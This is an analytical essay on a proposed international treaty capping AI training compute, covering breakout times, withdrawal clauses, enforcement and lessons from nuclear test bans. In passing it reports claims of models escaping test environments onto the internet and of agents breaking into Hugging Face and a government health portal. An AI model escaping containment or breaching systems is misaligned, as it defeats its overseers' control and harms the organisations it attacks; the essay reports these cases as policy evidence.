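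Sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If racing alone is worth 10 without sabotage, an even chance that the rival wrecks the project and leaves the racer with nothing reduces that to 5. Inspectors then need a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat instead of 78 per cent. If the rival succeeds four times out of five, racing alone is worth 2, and each side does best to hold back if the other does. A treaty would then partly serve to achieve the same result without the attacks.

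Saboteurs can attack only what they can find, and a small hidden cluster might escape notice. The threat of sabotage therefore deters an open race more than it deters secret violations of a low training limit. Sabotage is also dangerous, because a government might attack a project it had misjudged, and the victim might retaliate.

### What China wants

American opponents of a ban often assume that China would not stop. Graylin, whom Lindsay interviews in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, thinks this is one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. He calls the claim that China will keep racing and win if the United States slows down "complete BS".

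Some evidence supports Graylin. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar plan, often called "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models a year or two behind America's in the meantime, and make up for it by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

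China also already regulates AI heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's rules, which include compulsory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. The rules show that Beijing can impose such requirements on its own companies, but not that it would let foreigners check compliance or that it would cap the size of training runs.

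A government with little interest in superintelligence is less tempted to break a ban on building it. In the model of a leader and a laggard, a laggard with a small W is content to pause even if it doesn't greatly fear catastrophe. But the same lack of interest gives China less reason to sign. A government that wants better factory software and doubts that superintelligence will come sees a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a restriction with no matching benefit.

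Public statements from China in September 2026 were mostly hostile to the American debate. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive AI development and condemned fear-mongering and vicious competition. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times, said, "No company will actually slow down," and added that each wanted only the others to. These statements were responses to an American essay that also proposed tighter controls on chips for China, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a treaty that bound both sides equally.

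Chinese companies have given little sign of wanting limits either. ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to rush out new models, and reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of running a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to learn from them. A company that puts so much effort into catching up would probably resist a rule that held it just behind the leader. The Center for American Progress (2026) urges the US and Chinese governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI despite their rivalry and lack of trust.

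### Freezing a lead

Chinese critics say that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead, which is the opposite of the American critics' complaint. Ma thinks American companies began to call for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast and the lead was getting harder to keep. Sinha similarly argues that requiring a certificate for every model above some level of capability would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the rule took effect. India is further behind than China, and Sinha notes that any measure designed to slow China would slow India too.

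The two complaints can both be right, because they concern different outcomes. A treaty would favour the United States if everybody kept it, but it would favour China if China broke it in secret. An American official who expects cheating and a Chinese official who expects compliance could therefore each think the same treaty favours the other side.

MIRI's draft would preserve much of the American lead. Companies could keep using their existing models, the best of which are American, and American companies would keep far more chips to run them on. But every country could train new models up to the ceiling, and better methods would let those models catch up with the old ones, perhaps within a few years. The draft's restrictions on research would slow that improvement and so make the American lead last longer. The draft would barely affect China's strength in factories and robots.

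The US Senate considered a version of this objection in October 1999, when it debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Clinton administration argued that a worldwide ban would lock in an American advantage, because the United States had more test data than any other country and the money and computers to maintain its warheads without further explosions. A House committee had reported that May that China had stolen American warhead designs. Supporters of the treaty replied that China would struggle to turn stolen designs into reliable weapons if it couldn't test them.

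Opponents, among them the Republican senators Jon Kyl and Jesse Helms, did not believe the advantage would last. Warheads age, and the programme for maintaining them by simulation was new and unproven, so the United States might need to test again if a serious fault appeared. They also expected the United States to obey the treaty strictly, freezing its own arsenal, while less scrupulous countries improved theirs with explosions too small to detect.

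Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and it failed. Party politics and a hurried debate contributed to the defeat, so the vote is an imperfect test of the argument. Still, the United States had by far the most to gain from a freeze and rejected one, largely because its senators did not trust the checks and wanted to keep their freedom to act. American negotiators who presented an AI treaty as a way to preserve the country's lead could expect the same response.

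Supporters of an AI test ban would have an easier time on one point than supporters of the nuclear test ban did, because a trained model doesn't decay like a warhead. A company can copy the weights and run them unchanged for decades, so nobody would need new training runs just to keep old models working. But when the Senate debated the nuclear treaty in 1999, the United States had a lead of decades. Its lead in AI is a matter of months, and many senators would rather try to extend it than preserve it.

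During negotiations over the nuclear test-ban treaty, India argued that it would favour the countries already ahead. India refused to sign in 1996, partly because the treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals with no timetable for giving them up, and it carried out nuclear tests two years later. China would have a similar grievance against an AI treaty that held it a few months behind the United States. The obvious concession would be to ease controls on chip exports, but Amodei wants to tighten them, and every extra chip would make it easier for China to cheat.

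## What happens when a party cheats, leaves or never joins

A government that wants a forbidden model can train it secretly while still a member of the treaty, leave the treaty and train it openly, or stay outside from the start. Arms-control specialists call a rapid move of this kind breakout, and the time it takes is the breakout time. Other governments can stop it only if

D + L < B,

where D is the time they need to notice, L the time they need to agree on a response and carry it out, and B the breakout time.

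Open withdrawal can be the fastest route to a banned training run, because a government that doesn't have to hide the run can use every chip in the country. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling within hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Everyone would know the government was leaving, so the time to respond would depend mostly on how much notice it had to give. A secret run has to use fewer chips and takes weeks or months, but much of that time may pass before anyone notices. A state outside the treaty with no AI chips would be slowest, since it would first have to obtain them or learn to make them.

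Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their draft makes breakout too quick because it leaves AI chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would stop rogue states. This optimism is more persuasive for a small state than for the United States or China, which no other country could easily stop.

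### A secret run of three months

Suppose a member hides 3,000 H100s, worth about $90 million, and starts a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling. The run would take about 95 days. The timetable below uses the deadlines in the annotated draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection. The other dates are invented and fairly optimistic.

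| Day | Compute used so far | What the other states do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling | Nothing |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | An intelligence agency notices the site, and its government complains |
| 45 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | The deadline for an explanation passes |
| 48 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Inspectors enter, after a council vote that took two days |
| 60 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | The council finds a violation |
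| 95 | 10²⁵, run complete | Sanctions have had five weeks to work |

Even if the run stopped on day 60, the government would have a model, because developers save copies of the weights during training. The latest copy would have been trained with about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. If the agency had noticed the site on day 80 instead, the council would have reached its finding five days after the run ended.

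The weights of the largest Llama model, an 800-gigabyte file, take about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Inspectors have no way to show that a government has deleted its last copy of such a file, whereas they can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records.

They could still take away the chips, which would prevent further training and limit how many copies of the model could run at once. But MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared, and those have enough memory to run a model of that size.

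With today's methods this breach would do little harm, since companies already sell models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would matter if better methods had made a run of that size dangerous.

The drafters modeled the deadline for explanations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says they cut this to five days because digital developments spread so fast, and that even five may be too long.

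### How the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines how much time countries would have to respond during a pause that lasts for years. In the model, one country is six months behind the leader and at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

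If both countries agree to pause but keep installing chips, doubling their computing capacity every six months, a follower that started cheating after one year would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months. If it started after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap between the countries' models had not changed. Detection that took ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year into it.

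A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months. This limit falls to 14.8 months if the leader needs a month to act after it detects a breach, and to 10.9 months if it needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

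Catching up takes even less time when the two countries are more alike. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also counts overtaking the leader's frozen level as a decisive success, even though in the same example a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The window would shrink more slowly under the MIRI draft, whose council could limit chip production. But if members keep adding chips, a response time that is fast enough when they sign will later be too slow.

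The level of monitoring in the example is also lower than many supporters of a ban would accept. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

### Leaving with notice

Most arms-control treaties let a member leave if it gives notice. The Limited Test Ban Treaty requires three months' notice, according to the text in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament (*HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962*). The departing state must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it makes that judgement itself. Later treaties copied this clause with different notice periods.

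| Agreement or proposal | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 6 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| Annotated AI draft | 12 months |

A state that leaves a nuclear test ban after three months' notice still needs years to test and build new warheads, so the notice is only a small part of the warning other states get. But a government that left an AI treaty could use 20,000 H100s to pass MIRI's ceiling a day and a half after its notice ran out, so nearly all of the warning would come from the notice period. It could also spend those months collecting data and trying out its code on small runs, then start the large run as soon as the notice ran out.

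North Korea showed how little a notice period can achieve. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke notes that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, after other governments had failed for nearly four years to stop it.

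Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the treaty got enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site takes 12. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

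The calculation depends on a high training limit, since a gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, an outsider could carry out a forbidden run with a thousand chips in an existing building. The members would then have no construction to warn them, and their four months would be far too long for Finke's purpose.

To protect the remaining members, Article XV of the annotated draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining members can still take the treaty's protective actions against it after it leaves. But a government that leaves to build advanced AI will not first give up the means of doing so, so nearly any departure by a major AI power would breach the treaty. The clause might also discourage governments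 from joining. The United States used withdrawal clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the Senate would probably insist on a clause that the country could use.

### States that never join

A state that never joins the treaty breaks no promise by training a large model, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

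The main defence against outsiders is to control the supply of hardware. The annotated draft sets a presumption against selling outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would need the agency's permission to sell outsiders even ordinary advanced chips. Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposal would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Because few factories make advanced chips, these controls could delay an outsider for years. They would also give governments a reason to join.

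The delay is much shorter for a country that already has chips when the treaty takes effect. A thousand H100s could reach the draft's limit for modifying an existing open model in about three days, and the export ban would not slow that work. To deal with such a country, members would have to persuade it to join, buy its chips or take them by force.

### From inspections to force

The simplest response to a breach is to start training again, but Gan's model shows why threatening to do so might not deter anyone. If a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. People who think a race would probably be fatal therefore need a different threat, and the drafters offer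 several.

The mildest response to suspected cheating is an inspection. The annotated draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A majority of the agency's council must approve each one. No country can veto an inspection, but the inspected country must approve the inspectors. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before the inspectors go in, but these searches would not stop anyone from sending a model's weights out over a cable.

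If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, cut off supplies of new chips and order the state to give up chips it already has. Losing new supplies would hurt over several years, as old chips wore out and rivals bought better ones, but it would not interrupt a training run in progress. Giving up existing chips would interrupt the run, but only if the government obeyed the order.

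Finke mentions a quicker method that other researchers have proposed, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. A party could then halt another's development by withholding its key. This would be bloodless and might be the most useful addition to the list. However, it would work only on chips with a lock that their owner could not remove, and it would let a rival switch off much of a country's AI industry. Finke assumes that it will not be available.

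The next step is sanctions, which the annotated draft lists as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. These can badly damage an economy, but they usually take years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all. A government that expected a decisive advantage in three months might reasonably decide to put up with them.

The last step in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is what Article XII calls protective actions. Members may sabotage AI development through cyberattacks, seize clusters of chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. They may act against members and non-members alike if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to. The draft defines an unauthorised run above the training limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

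Such an attack could start a war, and if the target were the United States or China, the war could be nuclear. The drafters acknowledge that protective actions are escalatory and set conditions on them. An attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

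These conditions might reassure a member that had accepted them in advance and could see that the attack was limited, but an outsider has not accepted them. The draft requires no vote before an attack, so the attacker judges the evidence itself, and governments make mistakes about such evidence, as the United States did about Iraq in 2003. Sanctions and appeals to the United Nations are supposed to come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". When a forbidden run takes only weeks, nearly every case is time-sensitive, so the exception could easily become the normal procedure.

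The drafters' more basic reply is that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who agrees may accept the risk of war, particularly if the threat is credible enough that nobody has to carry it out. But a government that thinks the danger is much smaller would see the article as permission to bomb a computer centre because of what somebody might build there.

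The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims it can cover pre-emptive action. Bethlehem (2012) records a long-running dispute over whether the article allows force only after an armed attack, as some lawyers think, or also against an imminent one, as British governments have long held. Even the British view requires an imminent attack, and a training run is not obviously the start of one.

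A treaty could not simply grant permission to use force itself. *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (Koplow 2016) considers a future ban on all nuclear weapons that lets a new body without vetoes authorise force against violators. But Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over any other treaty. A commenter on a repost of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knows of no treaty that allows force against a non-member except in collective defence, and adds that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq is no precedent because it was unlawful. A powerful government might act anyway, as Israel did, but others would then have a legal argument for helping the country attacked.

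### What inspectors have been able to compel

The IAEA is the body that people most often propose as a model for AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the agency can inspect and report but cannot punish. If it finds a breach, it refers the case to the UN Security Council and its own members, who decide what to do.

Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that it had not told the truth about its plutonium. In early 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and the Security Council merely called on it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, until North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006.

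Iran took longer but gave up more. Its secret nuclear work was exposed in 2002, and the UN first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil treats this as evidence that pressure can work but depends on great-power politics, since the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The first UN sanctions came more than four years after the exposure and the deal came 13 years after it, while the imaginary training run described above took 95 days.

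In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. The attacks badly damaged the plants. But Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. Model weights would be far easier than uranium to move before an attack.

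The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal powers, including challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice, but no member requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack it and Russia supported a deal. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but later used chemical weapons again. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it from tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil adds that the OPCW opened no official investigation when the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

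These bodies have been fairly good at establishing facts, but have depended on powerful states to act on them. That is a serious problem for an AI treaty, because the two countries most capable of breaking it, the United States and China, both have vetoes in the Security Council. The annotated draft gives no country a veto in its own council, but that council can only call for sanctions and recommend force. If it takes a case to the United Nations, as the drafters suggest it might, the Security Council vetoes apply. Enforcement against either country would then depend on what the other was willing to do.

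Companies are easier to compel than governments. Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that private firms would probably carry out much of the forbidden development, so drafters should study the International Criminal Court (ICC) as well as the arms inspectorates. The ICC enforces international law against individuals, but under its principle of complementarity it takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. An AI treaty could leave most enforcement to national authorities, with an international body stepping in when they failed. That body could also stop a firm from training a model illegally in one country and profiting from it in another.

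Pearce also recommends the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation, because a case might involve a company in one country, engineers in a second and a data centre in a third. These rules, too, depend on governments, because the ICC has no police. When President Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024, Mongolia ignored its duty as a member to arrest him on the court's warrant. The United States, China and Russia are not members. Pearce concedes that the court tries people, not companies, and that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court.

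Fines like those in the EU's AI Act are more realistic. For the most serious breaches, the act allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A government that wanted to comply with the treaty could also cut off a company's electricity or arrest its managers within hours. These measures would not help if the government itself had ordered the training run.

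## Whether the conditions that produced nuclear test bans exist for AI

Sanctions, inspections and threats of force work only if governments want a treaty enough to use them. In 1963, after nearly five years of failed talks, the American, Soviet and British governments wanted a test ban enough to sign one. Six circumstances helped them. The public was afraid of fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders. The superpowers were roughly equal in strength. States owned the technology, and only a few had it. Ending tests above ground had almost no economic cost.

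One treaty can't show which of these conditions were necessary, and the treaties of 1974 and 1996 came about without some of them. The conditions are still a useful checklist for AI.

### Fear of fallout

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll with a yield of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. A few years later, volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth. The teeth contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that the body stores in bone as if it were calcium.

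Fallout from nuclear tests contaminated milk, so parents could object to the tests themselves, whatever they thought of nuclear weapons. A training run produces no fallout, and any catastrophe would come later, from what the model did or what people did with it. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, said there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left no doubt about the danger of the bomb.

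There is more to worry about now than in 2023. A 2026 Russian-language essay on the Azerbaijani site Minval mentions reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission. But the essay argues that the threat is still too abstract to sustain political pressure, because these incidents did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives.

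Opinion polls suggest that many people are worried about AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and the survey doesn't show how many people would base their vote on the issue.

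Data centres have had more effect on votes. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that midterm voters of both parties showed they opposed unchecked growth in data centres, which neighbours blame for noise and pollution. These nuisances are the closest thing AI has to fallout, because the activity itself causes them. But a government can deal with them without stopping any training. "Make them pay your community, but take advantage," Trump told reporters on 20 November. In 1963 governments dealt with the fear of fallout by moving the tests underground, and much of the protest faded. A campaign against data centres could similarly win quieter cooling and cheaper electricity while training runs kept growing.

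### The Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came within one or two decisions of nuclear war, according to the Minval essay. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed the test ban.

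Nothing comparable has happened with AI. In the worst incidents in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Neither caused a confrontation between two governments. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider."

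Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that a crisis isn't essential. The test-ban talks began in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, and no comparable crisis preceded the treaties of 1974 and 1996. Washington and Beijing also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, without waiting for a disaster. But talks are much easier to begin than to finish, and the 1958 talks had stalled by the time of the missile crisis.

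A crisis could also make a test ban less likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials who reason this way would probably respond to a devastating cyberattack by training stronger models. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, neither side could have made itself safe by building more warheads.

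### Rough parity

The superpowers' nuclear arsenals were unequal in 1963, when the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. By the end of 1962 the Americans had carried out 300 tests and the Soviets 221. Despite these differences, each country could do the other unbearable damage.

Each side could also believe that it was not losing. The Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons. McNamara, the American defence secretary, told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress by confining both countries to underground tests, in which the Americans had more experience.

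By comparison, an American lead in AI of several months looks small. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. The United States, meanwhile, wants to protect its lead.

For a test ban, the value of a lead in AI matters more than its size. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not level off. Once a country could destroy its enemy, another thousand warheads gained it little. An official who thinks each further month of lead in AI brings more power has much less reason to accept a freeze. If that official is wrong, the two countries are already close enough to parity for a treaty.

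An article published by NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, gives a more hostile reading, in which China favours AI arms control because it is behind and means to cheat while Americans obey. The article compares this to arms control with the Soviet Union. The 1963 treaty is a poor example of such cheating, because the Soviet Union never tested above ground again. Debris from some of its underground tests did leak across borders, but so did debris from some American tests. However, other countries would have noticed a Soviet test in the atmosphere, so this record is weak evidence that a government would keep a promise it could break in secret.

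### States, companies and the number of participants

Governments built every nuclear weapon and decided on every test. In AI, companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. The companies also have investors to satisfy and money to spend on lobbying.

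Kennedy still faced a lobby, even though nuclear weapons development was publicly owned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy accepted these conditions, which is one reason the treaty did so little to slow weapons design.

Private ownership of AI companies makes a ban politically harder, but governments can still restrict what the companies do. Trump said in November that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips. An administration willing to control where companies build and whom they serve could presumably also limit the size of the models they train.

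The number of participants in an AI test ban would depend on where it set the computing limit. Four states had tested nuclear weapons by August 1963, and three of them signed that year's test ban. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China now control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and think the two countries could decide what controls advanced systems should have. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would mostly affect a few companies in those two countries. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect dozens of developers. Models only one generation behind the frontier are also free to download.

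The 1963 treaty also worked without France and China. The two countries set off about 70 more explosions in the atmosphere, which did harm, but the air was still far cleaner than if all five powers had kept testing there. But if an AI treaty's purpose is to prevent even one superintelligence, a single country outside the treaty with enough chips could defeat it.

### An activity that was cheap to stop

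Nuclear tests did not produce anything for sale. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty hindered American plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, but no industry depended on those plans. The armed forces also lost little, because they could continue testing underground.

AI fails this condition more clearly than any of the other five, because training runs make the models that companies sell. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after the summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit above today's largest runs would come closest to meeting the condition because it would cost nobody anything at first, but it would not stop any runs at first either.

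### The critics of the nuclear comparison

Afina and Lewis dispute the checklist's premise that a nuclear treaty is a sensible model for AI. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country that can't get either can't build one. Both materials give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can find minute traces of them. AI is software with uses in every part of society, so Afina and Lewis expect it to be difficult or impossible to contain, and conclude that inspections like the IAEA's would not work. They prefer something like the American system for approving medicines, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments.

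Klyman and Piliero add that peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology can be separated. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, so a country can give up producing both and still generate electricity. But the same AI model that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Intelligence agencies can also detect reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but they can't detect the copying of an open model, and further training can easily and cheaply remove such a model's safeguards.

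The Minval essay makes some of the same points about tracking and private ownership, but it also argues that admirers of nuclear treaties give them too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get nuclear weapons and succeeded.

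The critics disagree about how well nuclear inspections have worked. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the 1980s as the exception. The essay overstates what force achieved when it says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq continued the programme in secret after the 1981 strike and was close to a bomb ten years later.

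Most of the technical objections concern finished models, but a test ban would apply earlier. Klyman and Piliero acknowledge that both technologies need finite physical inputs, advanced chips for advanced models and fissile material for bombs. They accept that hardware controls can limit who builds cutting-edge models, but consider it next to impossible to prevent misuse or copying afterwards. For a supporter of a ban, that difficulty is a reason to stop the training run.

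AI does depend on scarce equipment, but chips are much harder to trace than uranium. Particles of enriched uranium can cling to equipment for years and show how highly the uranium was enriched. A chip used in a forbidden run looks like any other chip unless it has a reliable log of its use.

For decades the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI falls every year.

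Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than what they can build. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which made American and Soviet warships give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest similar notice of AI incidents or large training runs. They also cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Promises about behaviour are easier to obtain than limits on capability, but they leave every country free to build any system it likes, so they don't address the concern that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

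### What test bans achieved

The figures below follow the usual count of 2,056 nuclear tests. Other counts differ slightly, because some treat several explosions set off together as one test.

| Period | Tests worldwide | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1954 | 70 | 7 |
| 1955–1962 | 480 | 60 |
| 1963 | 50 | 50 |
| 1964–1973 | 626 | 63 |
| 1974–1983 | 536 | 54 |
| 1984–1990 | 249 | 36 |
| 1991–1996 | 35 | 6 |
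| 1997–2026 | 10 | 0.3 |

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not reduce testing. The average number of tests per year was slightly higher in the ten years after 1963 than in the eight years before, which included a moratorium. American tests rose from about 31 a year in 1955–1962 to about 45 a year, all underground, in 1964–1970.

Arsenals also kept growing, from roughly 33,000 warheads worldwide in 1963 to more than 60,000 by 1986. The Soviet stockpile grew about tenfold over that period. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several small warheads, using designs it had tested underground after signing the treaty. The world total later fell to about 12,000 because of the end of the Cold War, agreements on the weapons themselves and the retirement of old warheads.

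The treaty did reduce fallout. Before it, nuclear tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air. The amount peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell for decades. The reduction in fallout greatly benefited public health and was what most protesters had asked for.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a better record, with ten tests in the thirty years since it opened for signature, all by countries that had not signed it. But testing had nearly stopped before anyone signed. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France carried out six more in 1995 and 1996, partly to gather data for computer simulations, and then accepted the ban. The treaty helped make this halt permanent after the main powers had largely learned what they wanted to know from testing.

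The halt in nuclear testing may have limited newcomers more than the established powers. India said it had exploded a thermonuclear device in 1998, but one of the scientists involved said in 2009 that the device had not worked properly. India has not tested again, so outsiders still doubt the design. Because other states observe a moratorium, another test would be diplomatically riskier. The established powers have found ways to keep developing their arsenals. By most estimates, China has more than doubled its stockpile since 1996 without declaring a test. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

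This record suggests that a partial ban removes the harm caused directly by the forbidden activity, while effort moves to whatever remains legal. If an AI treaty stopped only the largest training runs, companies could still put more into post-training, inference, better data and runs just below the limit. Governments could announce a success while capabilities kept improving, much as warhead design did after 1963.

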